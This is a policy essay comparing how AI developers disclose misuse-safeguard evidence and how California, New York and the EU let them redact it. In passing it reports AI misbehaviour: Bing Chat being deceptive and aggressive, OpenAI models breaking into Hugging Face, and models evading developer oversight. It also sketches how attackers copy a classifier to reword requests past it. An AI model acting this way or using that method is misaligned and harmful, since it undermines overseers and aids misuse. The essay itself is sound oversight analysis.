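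OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

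OpenAI has published early guidelines for safety cases, but no completed safety case appears to be public. Even if one were published, it might not replace a Safeguards Report, because evidence that a model stays contained during training doesn't show that customers can't misuse it after release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers both training and misuse by customers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The reviews examine both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI runs the same biological and cyber misuse classifiers on internal use as on the public product. It also brings in outside testers before releasing its most capable models.

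After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse across multiple accounts. In 2025 OpenAI was planning a programme for vetted customers, and it now has a similar one in Rosalind, a life-sciences service for approved researchers. OpenAI has also committed to investigating any safeguard failure, even if no one was harmed, and to disclosing it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the internal Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞.

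### Google DeepMind

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The six-page card included very little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller account after the public had been using the model for weeks.

In August 2025 *TIME* reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and others. The dispute depends partly on whether an "experimental" model counts as released. The signatories were more convincing on this point, because the label doesn't change how much a model can help an attacker. Their claim of a breach is less certain, because the commitments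 call for public transparency but set no deadline.

Google's documents for later models contain more on weapons risks. Its safety policy defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could add substantially to the risk of severe harm, and sets lower alert thresholds so the company has time to prepare. In the August 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google reported that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added safeguards as a precaution while it continued testing. It did not report how well each safeguard worked, although OpenAI had done so for its own safeguards two weeks earlier.

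In November 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its safety policy. The report concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability level, so Google was still relying mainly on the argument that its model couldn't do the harm. That argument is legitimate if the tests are sound, but it leaves readers with little idea of how the safeguards would perform if the tests had underestimated the model. Google named the AI Security Institute and several private firms as outside testers, but it didn't publish the kind of detail on safeguard failures that OpenAI did.

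### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly for doing so. It published one in August, along with a new Risk Management Framework.

xAI's framework sets a public numerical standard for releasing a model, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered. xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Outsiders can test a model against this number and show that the company missed it. But the standard is loose. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Like any block rate, the number also means little without the list of requests tested.

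In the Grok 4 model card, xAI reported answer rates far below this limit, even when testers added jailbreaks, and described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. The tests mainly used prepared prompts, so they don't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new way past the safeguards, which was the main question in Anthropic's public challenge.

xAI is open about its right to withhold information. Its framework allows it to redact publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, and to give unredacted versions to qualified outside red teams or government agencies. It is not obliged to share them with anyone, and a reader of the Grok 4 card can't tell whether xAI used either power.

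### The four companies compared

OpenAI reported how many universal attacks outside testers found in its product, but not how long the testers took to find them. Anthropic gave times for its public challenge but didn't say how many methods testers found in its later bounty. A reader would need both figures for the same system to judge how hard it was to break.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | OpenAI (ChatGPT agent) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and 3 Pro) | xAI (Grok 4) |
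|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | General type of attacker; details internal | Two types of attacker and the method for choosing critical steps; the steps withheld | Capability levels for weapons help; little on how attackers would evade safeguards | Types of forbidden help; little on attackers |
| Test design | Public challenge, bug bounty, automated attacks, small novice trial | Tests of each layer, expert red-teaming, novice quizzes | Mainly tests of what the model can do | Mainly prepared prompts, with and without jailbreaks |
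| Numbers | Many for the challenge, few for the bounty | Scores for separate layers, none for the whole system | Few on safeguards | Answer rates and a public limit of 1 in 20 |
| Failures | Four people beat the challenge; "several" methods found in the bounty | Seven universal attacks, three partial vulnerabilities, 16 submissions above the internal thresholds | Little detail | Rates only, with little on individual failures |
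| Residual risk | Forecast of public jailbreaks on at most one day in five to ten | Five risks described, none quantified | Rests mainly on the model staying below the critical levels | Rests mainly on the answer-rate limit |
| Outside testing | Challenge and bounty participants; no outside verdict on the argument | Findings from FAR.AI and the UK institute; none from the US centre | Testers named; little on safeguard failures | No detailed outside findings |
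| Notice of withholding | General note; two omissions marked in place | General note; no omissions marked | No omissions marked | General right to redact; no omissions marked |

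## What the law lets developers redact

In 2025 companies decided for themselves what to leave out of their public safety documents. California has had a law on the subject since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. All three let developers withhold details of their misuse safeguards from the public. Under the EU code a regulator still gets the unredacted text, but neither state requires developers to hand over what they redact.

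### California's grounds for redaction

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its most extensive requirements on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

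The company must also publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. SB 53 does not require a company to write or publish a safeguard report.

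A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These grounds don't cover everything that companies withheld in 2025. Anthropic's redacted report on Claude Opus 4, for example, left out preliminary analyses, and California's list of grounds doesn't include unfinished work. It is also unclear whether a general note like Anthropic's would satisfy SB 53 or developers must explain each redaction.

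SB 53 lets a developer decide for itself which redactions are "necessary", and no official has to approve the result. The law firm ZwillGen, in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), warned developers against excessive redaction and left it to their legal teams to work out what they could safely withhold. SB 53 also has no balancing test, so a redaction that is necessary to protect a trade secret is allowed however much the public would have gained from the information. The Seoul commitments, though voluntary, do call for companies to weigh their commercial secrets against the benefit to society.

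### Leaving a fact out of a summary

The bigger weakness is that SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. A company that redacts a test result in its summary must tell readers it did so and keep the unredacted result for five years. Neither rule applies if the company leaves the result out of the summary altogether. The law therefore gives companies a reason to publish a short summary rather than a longer one with visible redactions.

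The law sets some limits on what a summary can leave out. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer would probably break this rule if it told readers that its filter stopped nearly all dangerous requests but left out a test in which the filter missed a third of them. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, so one that promised to publish its test results would have to do so, which also makes it safer to promise less.

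### What California receives in confidence

SB 53 sets up a confidential channel to California's Office of Emergency Services, but developers have to send very little of the evidence in a safeguard report through it. Large developers send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, such as the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight while staff are using it. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The risk that a customer gets help with a weapon belongs in the public transparency report instead.

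Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A jailbreak alone doesn't count as an incident. Misuse by a customer counts only once a catastrophic risk has led to harm. A company that discovers a serious flaw in its filter therefore doesn't have to tell the state if it knows of no resulting harm.

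The definition has already proved too narrow in another case. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

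SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblower reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

Legislators weakened an earlier draft of SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, had developers file assessments of internal use confidentially instead of disclosing them publicly, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The audits were probably the biggest loss for anyone worried about redactions, since an auditor could have read the redacted material.

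### The EU's full report and public summary

The EU relies much more on disclosure to a regulator. Its rules on safeguard information are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

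A company that signs the code writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model. The report sets out the risks, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company redacts only what national security law requires before giving the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office also gets the company's full safety framework.

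The public gets only summaries of the two documents, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information, which is a broader category than trade secrets. The summary of a model report should still describe the test results and safeguards in general terms. Unlike California's law, the code doesn't require companies to tell readers what kind of information is missing and why.

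### OpenAI's framework as an example

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both SB 53 and the EU code. It describes the document as its complete frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety & Security Framework under the EU code. The AI Office can therefore read the separate framework, but Californians can't. OpenAI doesn't describe how the two documents differ, and SB 53 doesn't seem to require it to, because a framework only has to describe the company's approach to each topic.

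The public document is fairly specific about when a model becomes dangerous. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI is much vaguer about the safeguards such a model needs. It promises "appropriate" ones and mentions classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, but gives no minimum standard for any of them. The document also omits the efficacy thresholds that OpenAI's staff set under the Preparedness Framework.

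The framework summarises OpenAI's general procedures, so it would not normally contain test results for a particular model, which go in the Model Report. OpenAI treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, although the EU version goes to a regulator in full, while the Californian version is public and need only be a summary. OpenAI has promised to publish "details" of its assessments, but it can decide how many.

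The EU system can also keep the regulator better informed after a model's release. OpenAI says it will update the Model Report for a model covered by the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". A jailbreak that defeated the main safeguards could meet that test even if nobody had used it to cause harm, and the AI Office would then receive the updated report. Under SB 53, a company must publish a new transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

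### New York's lost access clause

New York nearly gave its own officials similar access. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says this version would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. It would also have required a yearly independent audit, with a summary for publication.

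Neither requirement is in the final law. Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature when she signed the first version, and she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as the same firm reported in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original text with one modelled on SB 53. Its grounds for redaction, duty to describe and justify each redaction, and five-year retention rule match California's almost word for word.

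New York could regain some of what it lost through a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the law creates and allows to write rules. The law specifically lets the office consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks or share their "plans and protocols", and the list is not exhaustive, so the office might also ask for test results. Until it writes such a rule, no New York official will routinely receive the text that companies redact. New York is also slightly more demanding about frameworks, which must describe "in detail" how a company handles each topic, whereas California's wording doesn't mention detail.

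### A withheld miss rate

Suppose a company is about to release a model in early 2027. In final tests, the model's real-time classifier missed 4% of dangerous biology requests. The company is subject to both state laws, has signed the EU code, and wants to keep that figure private.

In California, whether the company must explain leaving out a number depends on how it writes its transparency report. If it redacts the number from a sentence, it must tell readers that it removed a test result and why. It might argue that publishing the number would encourage attackers or help competitors, though the argument about attackers would be hard to defend because OpenAI has already published comparable figures for ChatGPT agent's monitors. If the company instead writes that the classifier "performed well in testing", it does not have to explain the omission unless the statement is misleading. It does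 not have to send the number to the state in either case.

Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty. The Attorney General would have to suspect a problem without seeing the redacted number, though an investigation or a lawsuit might reveal it.

A tip is most likely to come from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about what they reasonably believe to be a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection could be more useful than the redaction clause, because an employee can know what a summary omits. It doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, though a company may well use them for red-teaming.

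Under New York's RAISE Act, the company has the same choice between redacting the number and leaving it out. The state's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act doesn't allow private lawsuits and adds no whistleblower protection.

Under the EU code, the company can leave the classifier's 4% figure out of its public summary without telling readers. But if its case for release relies on the classifier, the figure belongs in the Model Report, which the AI Office will see. Officials who think 4% is too high can ask for more evidence, and the Commission can demand access to the model or order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and other confidential information private. Researchers or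 journalists could request the report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or public security.

| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must readers learn that the number is missing? | Yes, if the company redacts it; no, if it leaves it out of a summary | Same as California | No |
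| Which officials receive the number? | None routinely | None, unless the new office requires it | The AI Office, in the Model Report |
| Who can contest the decision? | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The Commission, including its AI Office |
| What can the public do? | Complain, but not sue | Complain, but not sue | Complain or request the document, which the Commission may refuse |

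The AI Office in Brussels may therefore know more about a Californian company's safeguards than any official in California does.

### Rules that nobody has tested

California's Attorney General does not appear to have publicly challenged a redaction under SB 53 by early December 2026, and nobody can enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start only in August 2026. The Commission could also question a company about a confidential report without announcing it, so a lack of public cases in Europe would be weak evidence of how strictly it reads the reports.

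No court has ruled on what a summary must include. A court might decide that a summary with no test results does not count as a summary of "results", which would close much of the gap in SB 53. It might equally decide that companies have wide discretion.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has yet to make in applying SB 53. It describes the law as an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. For misuse safeguards, the law so far relies much more on trust than on verification, because no state body routinely receives the evidence.

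Two California laws signed in September 2026 may help. They set up state recognition for independent verification organisations and rules for AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The register of auditors doesn't start until 2029.

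Governor Gavin Newsom wants to move faster. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), also from September, cites apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make bioweapons. Moses reports that it directed state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors embedded in companies. In November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by early December he was planning another order to let agencies start preparing for new AI safety laws before those laws pass.

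The federal government could undo some of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, and Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the threat comes from Congress and the courts. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

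## The case for keeping full reports private

Developers think they have good reasons to withhold what the law lets them keep private. Anthropic gave two in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). The company wants to be accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

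Developers usually give their reasons for keeping full reports private in a sentence or two. Two papers by researchers who want more disclosure describe its drawbacks in much more detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses what outside evaluators need to see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses what companies should reveal about models they use in their own research. Both groups think companies can manage most of the drawbacks, largely by showing sensitive details only to trusted readers under strict controls. People who want full reports kept private could agree with much of this.

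Besides helping attackers and competitors, publication might make staff write less frankly, mislead readers about unfinished work, and discourage companies from looking for weaknesses. A company that withholds too much can also publish the rest later, but it can't take back a published detail that turns out to help someone build a weapon.

### Help for attackers

A real-time classifier typically scores each request for danger and blocks it if the score is above a cut-off. An attacker who knew the cut-off and how the classifier worked could build a rough copy and reword a request until it passed the copy, without sending the developer anything that might get an account banned. The developer's collection of known jailbreaks would also be useful, because it would show which tricks the developer has and hasn't prepared for.

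Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort information about safeguards into three levels of disclosure, with the risk of a damaging leak rising at each level. The lowest level is a plain list of safeguards. The middle level includes filter cut-offs, filter design and performance figures, and the highest includes collections of attack prompts and direct access to the classifiers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues distinguish methods of shaping a model's behaviour, which generally don't reveal specific weaknesses, from safeguards that catch particular violations, which can. On that view, a company could safely explain how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but should be more careful about disclosing details of its monitoring.

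Some test questions are hazardous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing example questions that don't add to the hazard and sharing the others only with a restricted audience. The same reasoning justifies withholding the wording of jailbreaks and the detailed steps in a threat model, but not the number of testers, the hours they spent or how many universal jailbreaks they found. It is less clear whether performance figures should be withheld, although OpenAI judged it safe to publish several for ChatGPT agent.

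The same worry applies to confidential readers, because each extra copy of a report gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key for accessing public models in March 2026 and tried to reach its internal data in May. The attempt failed and METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses. A company therefore has some reason to limit the number of readers, even if it trusts all of them.

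### Help for competitors

Any company wants to keep its trade secrets from its rivals. AI developers can also argue that secrecy serves public safety, because a disclosure that helps rivals build more powerful models sooner gives everyone less time to prepare.

Anthropic gave this reason when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even a figure with no technical content might accelerate them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel they had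 to speed up their own research.

Protecting secrets from competitors is a much better reason to redact a report on research speed than a safeguard report. In a safeguard report, it could justify hiding how the company trained the model, what its unreleased models can do, and perhaps the design of a classifier that is unusually cheap to run. The case for hiding the classifier is doubtful, because rivals who copied it would save money but also make their models safer, and Anthropic has published research papers on how its classifiers work. Learning that forty people had spent a thousand hours attacking a filter would probably not help a competitor train a better model.

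### Frankness inside the company

The most important readers of a safeguard report are the people who decide whether to release the model. They need to know which results the staff distrust, where the argument is weak and who disagreed. If staff expect journalists and lawyers to read every sentence, they may soften their doubts or raise them only in conversation, and the company would then decide using a worse report.

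The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that companies are more open with outside reviewers who agree to keep their reviews confidential. But that work concerns what companies tell outsiders, and staff may behave differently when writing for colleagues.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a closer example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

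Anthropic did express more doubt in private, but this means the public got a firmer conclusion than the company itself held. Some frankness can also survive publication. Anthropic had its model, Claude, review part of the same risk report and published the review, which disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising one of the risk ratings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

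The need for frankness justifies, at most, keeping opinions, dissent and drafts private. A company could still publish its measurements, because the number of jailbreaks testers find doesn't depend on how freely staff write about them.

### Unfinished analyses

Anthropic's note on its May 2025 safeguard report lists preliminary analyses among the material it left out. A classifier tested against only a few attacks can look much stronger or weaker than it is, and people may remember the first figure long after the company corrects it. Even experts can struggle to interpret incomplete evidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence on Anthropic's research speed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to read it.

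This justifies delaying publication only until the work is finished. It also doesn't apply to anything the company relied on when it decided to release the model. If a result was firm enough to justify that decision, it is also firm enough to publish with a warning about its limits.

Finished reports can also be wrong. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because its February risk report had overlooked the platforms contractors use to give feedback on its models.

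### Lawsuits, bad press and the incentive not to look

The mistake behind that correction was serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search everything they had typed. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

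Anthropic published this partly to prompt other developers to check for the same problem. The Next Web put the 133 million chats in its headline and the result of the search further down. It also noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A casual reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was the careless company, when other developers might have the same problem and not have looked for it.

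Admissions can also bring political trouble. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent a follow-up letter listing questions that the company had failed to answer fully, including whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. The question was fair, but a company that had disclosed nothing would have had fewer questions to answer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, warns that without legal protection, people who discover a risk "may have strong reasons to suppress information" about it.

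Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, citing an earlier note by METR, also say that pressure to publish facts about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. The same could happen with red-teaming. A developer sets the length and prizes of its own bug bounty, so if it had to publish every universal jailbreak that testers found, the cheapest way to get a clean report would be to run a short bounty with small prizes. The public would then read reassuring results about a filter that testers had not attacked very hard.

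This is probably the best argument against forcing companies to publish weaknesses they found through voluntary testing, especially unfixed ones. But it doesn't justify hiding how much testing they did. Publishing the testing hours and prizes would reduce the problem, since readers could discount a score of zero jailbreaks if they saw that the testers had only an afternoon. Required minimum levels of testing would also help, as would the legal safe harbours that some workshop participants suggested.

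Confidentiality might not remove a company's incentive to withhold bad news. If a regulator can fine the company or block a release, the company may be almost as reluctant to give the regulator bad news as to publish it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that sharing findings with regulators limits public embarrassment but can't stop the regulators from finding the company's practices inadequate.

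### The charge of self-interest

All five reasons also suit the companies. In a December 2026 letter on Anthropic's behalf, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give a UK parliamentary committee the redacted parts of METR's assessment. She wrote that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off. In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), said White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

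However, a reason for secrecy can be valid even when it is convenient for whoever gives it. A bank has a selfish interest in keeping its vault combination secret, but its customers want that too. Some of the strongest supporters of publication accept this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, but accepts that they have to work around redactions for intellectual property. METR, where she works, didn't publish its own prompts or code with its report on the Hugging Face break-in.

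Anthropic disclosed its missing bioweapon filters, which a purely selfish company would have kept quiet about. Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because the company had voluntarily revealed alarming things. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check. Anthropic's record is a reason to trust its motives somewhat more, but it can't show that any particular redaction was justified.

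The charge is harder to answer when a company refuses to share the material with readers who would keep it private. Competition is a reason to keep the evidence from Anthropic's rivals, but not from a parliamentary committee. Byrne accepted the case for not publishing the material and asked for a confidential copy instead. The company could still worry about leaks, but it would need to explain why it couldn't control that risk with a committee when it had done so with METR.

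### Who checks the redactions

Defenders of private reports still have to explain how anyone would know that a redaction fits the reason given for it. If one company cuts the wording of a jailbreak, another cuts an embarrassing test score, and both say the missing text would help attackers, the public can't tell the two cases apart.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) allowed redactions if publishing the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal team and METR saw all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

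In METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing text. Readers can therefore learn that a redaction is material, but not necessarily whether it was justified, and METR could not restore the text.

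Someone who has read the full text can spot excessive redactions. In its review of the August 2026 risk report, Claude objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and argued that the company could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair, The Next Web reported, but published the report without the incident. Claude is not an independent judge of Anthropic, which made it, but it could compare the deleted text with the reason for deleting it.

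Even that comparison would be difficult for the May 2025 safeguard report, because a reader with both versions would still have to guess which reason in Anthropic's general note was meant to justify each cut.

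## The case for publishing the evidence

People who can't tell why a company cut a passage still have to decide how far to believe its conclusion. Those who want companies to publish more argue that people should believe a safety claim only as far as the visible evidence supports it. This rule doesn't assume that companies lie, because an honest company can also be wrong. Anthropic appears to have made an honest mistake when it overlooked the platforms where its bioweapon classifiers weren't running, and no outsider could have caught the mistake by reading its conclusions.

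Under the rule, readers who see no evidence should keep roughly the opinion they already had, which might rest on the company's record or on how hard such safeguards are to build. They aren't required to assume that the hidden evidence is bad, either.

Evidence can mislead if the company chooses which parts to show. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that selective disclosure biases the evidence policymakers rely on. In one of its examples, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat was sometimes deceptive and aggressive towards users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on the incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to protect trade secrets, but warns that low transparency makes AI systems harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study.

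### How much a reassuring summary is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's safeguards are adequate, and the company then publishes a reassuring summary. A company with adequate safeguards would publish one, say, 95% of the time. A company with inadequate safeguards might still do so, say, 70% of the time, because its staff might not know about the weakness, might have run the wrong tests, or might have left out the bad results.

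Out of 100 such companies, 60 have adequate safeguards, and 57 of those publish a reassuring summary. Of the 40 without adequate safeguards, 28 also publish one. So 57 of the 85 reassuring summaries, or about 67%, describe adequate safeguards. Reading one raises a reader's confidence that a company's safeguards are adequate by only seven points, from 60% to about 67%.

If independent experts examine the evidence and give inadequate safeguards a reassuring verdict only 20% of the time, 8 of the 40 weak companies pass. Then 57 of the 65 reassuring verdicts are correct, and the reader's confidence rises to about 88%.

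The difference comes from how much more likely good news is when the safeguards are good than when they are bad. It is about 1.4 times as likely (95 ÷ 70) with the summary alone, and 4.75 times as likely (95 ÷ 20) with scrutiny. The reader's new odds are the starting odds multiplied by this ratio. A sceptic who started at 30% would reach only 37% after reading the summary, but 67% after the experts' verdict.

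Five reassuring summaries would raise confidence from 60% to about 87% if each were independent evidence. They aren't independent if the same company writes all five, because whatever blind spot or incentive affected the first probably affected the rest.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows how often companies with weak safeguards publish reassuring summaries, and 70% may be too high for a company that expects outsiders to attack its model after release. At 40%, the summary alone would raise confidence to 78%. The rate should also depend on what the summary contains. A company with weak safeguards would find it harder to write a summary like OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent, which includes test scores and admits failures, than a paragraph of general assurances.

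The arithmetic supports scrutiny, but the scrutiny doesn't have to be public. Experts who read the full report confidentially could also catch most inadequate safeguards, and readers who trusted those experts could be just as confident. Supporters of publication therefore have to explain why a few trusted readers aren't enough.

### Reading silence as bad news

In the example, a company with good safeguards loses by keeping its evidence private, because readers stop at 67% when they could have reached 88%. The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions a seller will disclose everything without being forced to.

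Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing, or say that a box holds "at least" some number, but can't lie because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that fits what they have heard, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

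The same reasoning could apply to safeguards. Imagine four companies whose filters took skilled testers 100, 40, 10 and 1 hours to break. The 100-hour company publishes its result. Readers then know that the silent companies did worse, so the 40-hour company publishes to avoid being grouped with the other two, and the 10-hour company follows for the same reason. Readers can then tell that the last company did worst, even though it published nothing. If disclosure always worked like this, a law requiring it would be unnecessary.

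Grossman assumes that disclosure is free and that buyers can verify it. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to detect when the seller is withholding something. Readers of safeguard reports often can't, because they don't know which tests the company ran. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye studied why managers withhold even facts whose release wouldn't reduce the firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have anything to disclose. Similarly, a company that doesn't publish its testers' hours may never have recorded them.

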